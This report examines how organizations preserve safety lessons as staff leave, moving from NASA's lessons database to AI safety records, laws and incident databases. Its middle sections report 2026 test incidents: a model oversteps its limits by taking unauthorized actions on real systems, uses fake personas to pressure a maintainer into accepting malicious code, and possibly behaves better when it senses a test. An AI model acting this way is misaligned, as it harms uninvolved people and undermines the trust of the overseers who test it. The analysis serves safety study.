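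NASA's rules in 2002 and 2005 required managers to submit lessons throughout a project, but from 2007 they required lessons only at the end. By then, many of the people who had learned them had moved on, because a long project may have several managers and NASA disbands its teams quickly after launch to save money and staff other projects. In 2009 NASA's chief engineer sent a letter urging teams to hold a workshop as soon as they finished a major piece of work, while they were still together. He later acknowledged that the letter had made no measurable difference.

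The exception was the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds and operates many of NASA's robotic spacecraft. It contributed 10 to 15 lessons every year from 2005 to 2010, while most other centers contributed one or two a year or none. The laboratory had its own internal process covering all its projects, so recording lessons was already part of the job. This is a more likely reason for the difference than funding or compliance with the official process. Between 2008 and 2010 the laboratory received $70,000 for the work and submitted 35 lessons, whereas the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000, part of which paid for agency-wide activities, and submitted five. Glenn submitted so few even though it and the laboratory were the only centers that had fully followed the official process.

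The NASA Office of Inspector General questioned whether the database was worth its annual cost, which had reached $782,000. The chief engineer thought it was, based on monthly usage figures. The auditors' doubts are reasonable, but low use does not prove that the money was wasted. The Mars Polar Lander cost $113 million to develop, so the database would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss about every 140 years, leaving aside inflation and the managers' time. Neither audit compared failures in projects that used the database with failures in projects that did not, so nobody knows whether it prevented enough losses to cover its cost.

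### Searching old records with AI

NASA's managers disliked their database in 2001 largely because of its search function, which AI has made easier to fix. A language model can read 900 lessons in far less than two weeks and match them to a question by meaning. An engineer who asks whether a lander can do without a transmitter during descent could get the Mars Observer lesson, even if the entry never mentions landers.

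NASA's figures from 2012 give a rough idea of how much improving search alone could achieve. Suppose an earlier project learned something that a later one needs, and the two managers act independently and behave like those in the survey. The earlier manager contributes a lesson with probability 12/28, and the later one finds the database useful with probability 6/28, so the chance that both happen is about 9%.

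| Change | Chance that the lesson gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Everyone who searches finds what they need | 24% |
| The software also alerts people who never search | 43% |
| Every project also records its lessons | 100% |

These figures are optimistic, because a manager who contributed one lesson may have left out the one that mattered, and a reader may ignore a lesson after finding it. Even on these figures, perfect search would miss more than half the lessons, because nobody had recorded them.

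AI could also help record lessons by drafting an account of a near miss from that day's test logs and messages. The tester could then correct the draft in ten minutes instead of spending two hours writing one. That would ease the shortage of time that both NASA's managers and the engineers at the space research center complained about. It would not capture what people knew but never typed, and it could make the fear of blame worse. Staff who know that software is searching their messages for mistakes may discuss mistakes elsewhere.

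Most of the evidence for such tools so far, including the test used for *Mem++*, concerns whether they answer questions correctly. A company would also need to know whether its staff use the tool to find out why a rule exists before dropping it, and whether staff repeat fewer old failures as a result. It could measure the effect on failures by giving the tool to half its teams first and comparing how often known failures return in each half.

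An AI tool can also bring back outdated lessons. If two entries contradict each other because the technology changed between them, a search for similar wording may return the older one, and a fluent summary may hide its age. The tool should therefore show each lesson's date, the model it came from and a link to the original record.

### How the remedies compare

The entries in this table are inferences from how each remedy works, supported where possible by the studies above.

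| Remedy | Does it keep the reason as well as the rule? | Does it survive the closure of a whole team? | Can it keep outdated lessons in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined roles and procedures | Only if someone writes the reason next to the rule | Only if another team takes them over | Yes, especially under strict managers |
| Tools and automated tests | Rarely, unless the code includes an explanation | Yes, if someone maintains them | Yes, and an old test may give false reassurance |
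| Knowing whom to ask | Yes, while that person can be reached | Only through former members | Sometimes, if the expert has not kept up |
| Debriefs | Yes, for those who took part | Not without a written record | Seldom, since they deal with recent events |
| Lessons database | Yes, if entries describe what happened | Yes, if its owner is outside the team | It can mislead readers but cannot compel them |
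| AI search | Only if the reason is in the records | Yes, if successors have access | It can present an old lesson as current |

The remedies that best keep a rule in use tend to preserve the reason for it poorly. Debriefs and experienced colleagues explain a rule much better, but they depend on people staying. Expected terms of office, like the one the British institute now asks of its director, only delay their departure.

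Teams therefore have reason to use the remedies together. After a near miss, a team could hold a short debrief, write one page about what happened and link to that page in the test. NASA had a similar idea, but six of its ten centers did not connect their lessons to their engineering standards. With such a link in the checklist entry, the manager in the invented case would have found the account of the poison recipe while deciding whether to drop the check, without having to search for it and even if the engineer had left years earlier.

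The page also needs a review date and an owner outside the team. GAO reported that NASA kept lessons in its database indefinitely and that nobody checked whether they still applied. Ten years later, managers gave outdated content as a reason for not using the database. An AI company could ask the owner to repeat the original attack on each new generation of models, try a few variations and record the result. If the attack and its variations keep failing, the owner can retire the check or run it less often, keeping the page in case the weakness returns.

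A company could find out within days whether recording the reasons for safety checks helps new managers decide which ones to keep. It could give managers who are new to a safety team a list of 20 checks, including some that experienced testers know to be obsolete, and tell them there is time for only ten. Half the managers, chosen at random, would see only the names of the checks, and the other half would also see the failure that prompted each one. If the reasons help, the second group should keep more of the useful checks and drop more of the obsolete ones.

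## Records, laws and outside bodies that can preserve AI safety lessons

Once everyone who learned a lesson has left a company, the lesson can survive only in documents or with outsiders. The easiest documents to find are those companies publish. A safety framework contains rules and thresholds, usually with a general argument for them but seldom with the failure that prompted them. A model report, or system card, gives one model's test results at release and sometimes the testers' explanation of them. Incident reports come closest to preserving a whole lesson because they usually cover causes as well as events, but companies tend to write them only after something has gone visibly wrong.

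A weakness can persist after a developer publishes it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorized actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model convinces itself that its approach is acceptable, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, and its staff may have remembered them without knowing how to train them away. But the people who set up the tests could have used those cards as a reason to contain the models more tightly.

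Raw records can preserve events that nobody noticed at the time, so a developer can learn from them months later even if everyone who ran the test has left. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, but the scan missed some files. Staff came across those files in August only because they were collecting transcripts for a review by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and they found a fourth incident, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Transcripts capture events and the model's written reasoning, but someone still has to work out the causes.

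### Rewriting a rule book

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized it around five values: following what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people choose and act for themselves, and taking care over the work and the people it affects. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, explained some existing principles more clearly and added guidance on context and oversight, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

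A revision like this can improve a rule book. If staff add a rule after every failure and never remove one, newcomers cannot tell which rules matter. A general principle with a good explanation also covers cases nobody foresaw. But a detailed rule may be the only trace of a particular failure. If the company in the invented case had replaced "run split-request tests" with "test thoroughly", its checklist would have been shorter and seemed better, but it would have lost the last clue to the poison recipe.

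In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar overall, with the firmest prohibitions unchanged and most of the small edits improvements. However, he objected that OpenAI had treated the removal of two former sections, "love humanity" and "be curious", as a deletion of style guidance. Whether or not he is right about their importance, later staff searching for abandoned principles are unlikely to look under "style".

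OpenAI also lowered the rank of its rule on controlling side effects, the unintended consequences of a model's actions. The rule was at root level, where users and developers could not override it, and is now at user level, where users can. In the changelog entry that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI recorded this change but gave no reason.

A root-level instruction in the new version requires models to treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. This would be a sensible response to that summer's incidents. In one of them, an Anthropic model attacked a real programmer it had described as simulated. But the quoted passage doesn't mention any incident, so an editor in 2030 might see only an odd restriction that makes testing harder.

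The old wording can still be recovered, because OpenAI keeps a public archive of every released version of the Spec since the second, from February 2025. Anyone can see what changed, but the reasons survive only if someone wrote them down. The October revision probably lost little safety knowledge, since most of the retired text concerned style. The same method would be riskier in a safety framework, where deleting one line can end a test.

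### One incident, two accounts

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

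The report gives causes as well as events. The task was hard, and a setup error in some runs led the model to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had no system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran. Its staff had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

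The decision to allow open internet access remained in force after the conditions that justified it had changed. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that the people who made the decision had left, so this is a failure to review a rule, not evidence of loss through turnover. A note next to the internet setting with the reason for it and a review date might have prompted staff to reconsider it. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default.

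On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. This is consistent with AISI's total of ten, which includes one GPT-5.6 Sol run.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), written for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested possible causes. They started with a working summary, taken from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, that let the model continue a long task. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

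With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still attacked in every observed run. With all 16 and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. The model therefore probably didn't attack out of ignorance, and future testers who read this should know not to rely on asking a model whether an action is harmful.

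Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked detailed information about the training, which Anthropic has.

The two bodies also disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may account for part of the improvement in Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model. The disagreement is worth preserving because future staff who read only that newer models had stopped attacking might retire the test. The models would still need testing if they behaved well because they recognized the test.

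AISI and Anthropic have each published an account, which protects the lesson if either closes a team or stops publishing, as the US center did in June. The accounts are not fully independent, because the two organizations shared transcripts and discussed their findings. Only a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts, so some of the detail still depends on those people or on successors with the same access. METR's planned review would add a third account.

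### What the law makes companies keep

The law can require a company to keep an account even if the company chooses not to publish one. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how companies can meet those duties. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble SB 53, does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

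| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What companies must document | Training, testing and evaluation results; under the code, also important risk decisions and the reasons for them | A public safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same as California |
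| How long they must keep it | Under the code, 10 years after release for model records and at least 5 years for incident records | 5 years for anything they remove from a published document | Much the same as California |
| Incidents they must report | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious security breaches | Mainly events that cause death, injury or catastrophe, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as California |
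| Recipient and deadline | The AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | A state office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours |
| Staff with protection | Workers, contractors and former workers who report breaches of the Act | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents | No new protection; general state labor law applies |

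The EU code does the most to preserve the reasons incidents happened. It requires a company's incident report to set out the chain of events, analyze the root cause and include any related pattern of near misses. California requires only the date, why the incident qualifies for reporting, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, so a company could comply without explaining the cause.

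California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU code similarly requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. If SB 53 had been in force in April 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to explain why it was dropping its commitment to test specially trained versions of its models. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 and will have to justify any material change. This duty probably did not apply to the October revision of the Model Spec, because the Model Spec is a different kind of document.

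Most near misses fall outside these reporting duties, which depend largely on harm. Mythos 5's attack failed, and the model tried to deceive a software maintainer rather than its own developer, so the attack probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident in California. The poison recipe in the invented case would not count either, because the team found the problem before release. The EU code would still require the company to keep a description of the test and its result for ten years, longer than most of the people involved will stay.

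Records kept under these laws also help only the people who can read them. EU model records mostly stay with the company until the AI Office asks for them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. These arrangements protect secrets that attackers could use, but other developers may learn little from the records, and the regulators who can read them also lose staff.

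Whistleblower protections partly counter the exit agreements that have discouraged former employees from talking. The EU rules also cover people who have left. California's SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Neither law gives former testers a general right to tell a new employer how an old test failed, although that might be the most direct way to pass on the lesson.

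### A public record built from news reports

The AI Incident Database, which is open to everyone, numbers each incident and collects the published reports about it. McGregor (2020) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies kept making the same mistakes because the industry had no "collective memory" of its failures. In one incident in the database, a social network's software translated "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested the man who had posted it. A manager planning a translation feature could find this case and decide to label all translations as machine-generated.

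The database records alleged harms and near harms, but includes explanations of their causes only when the collected reports do. This was partly deliberate. The board of Partnership on AI, which launched the database, includes companies and nonprofits that often disagree, so McGregor designed the database to hold competing accounts and leave the analysis to its users.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. The database's editors had begun tagging official responses two years earlier, hoping that developers would supply the technical detail missing from news stories. They had tagged 163 reports as responses, but 97% did not meet the database's own definition. Many were reactions from victims, legislators or other outsiders, or comments that journalists had obtained from a company.

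Only five were official responses that a developer or user of the system had volunteered. One was Microsoft's post about Tay, a chatbot that began writing racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to learn and improve but didn't say what they had learned or would do differently. The database is therefore a much better record of Tay's failure than of the lessons from it.

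They contrast this with the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. A 2022 study of that crash by Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organizational and cultural ones. Macrae could do this because public investigators had already published detailed reports, which is rare for incidents in the database.

The database also has gaps in what it collects. It relies almost entirely on English-language media, which favor surprising or controversial events. Near misses inside a company seldom reach the news. A handful of volunteers have submitted hundreds of reports each. One told Richards and colleagues that they stopped searching for reports on an incident when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time. If a few such volunteers left, the public record of AI failures would become less complete.

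### Investigators and confidential reports in aviation

The database's founders modeled it on aviation's archive but did not give it investigators like aviation's. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board sends specialists to the scene of a crash, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, and it tracks each recommendation until closing it. Its reports preserve the causes of crashes and the reasons for new rules, even if the airline goes bankrupt and everyone involved retires. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and credits part of aviation's safety to the industry's study of its own accidents. Better aircraft and training also contributed, so the figure does not measure the value of the records alone.

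Aviation has a separate system for near misses because a lesson from one did not reach another airline in time. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United preserved the lesson internally by warning its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had no access to it. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

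The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send in confidential reports, and NASA removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. People find NASA easier to trust because it is not the regulator. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for a crime or an accident. The reports include the person's own view of why the event happened, which a flight recorder cannot capture. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports cannot show how common a problem is, and most are not investigated as thoroughly as a crash.

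Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose something similar for AI. They want organizations to set up simple channels for reporting near misses, protect the people who use them, and follow a fixed procedure to turn reports into new tests, rules and operator guidance. They also call for research on shared incident repositories and on ways to reconstruct what a complex AI system did. The procedure for using reports is the most valuable part, given how many managers ignored NASA's lessons database.

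The paper has no new data and does not say who should run the repositories. It suggests the rate of near-miss reports as one measure of an organization's health, but that rate is hard to interpret because it could rise if systems fail more often or if staff become more willing to admit problems.

Confidentiality would be harder in AI than in aviation. A report from one of many thousands of pilots is easy to disguise, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so the details of a failure might identify the company. A body outside the regulators could keep the full reports and publish only the general lesson and a suggested test, as the US center could do with its evaluations. Experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues are evidence that one developer's near miss can help another, though companies might object that their models are too different. Six of the seven models in their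 replay of the July incident, four from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, often attacked even in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.
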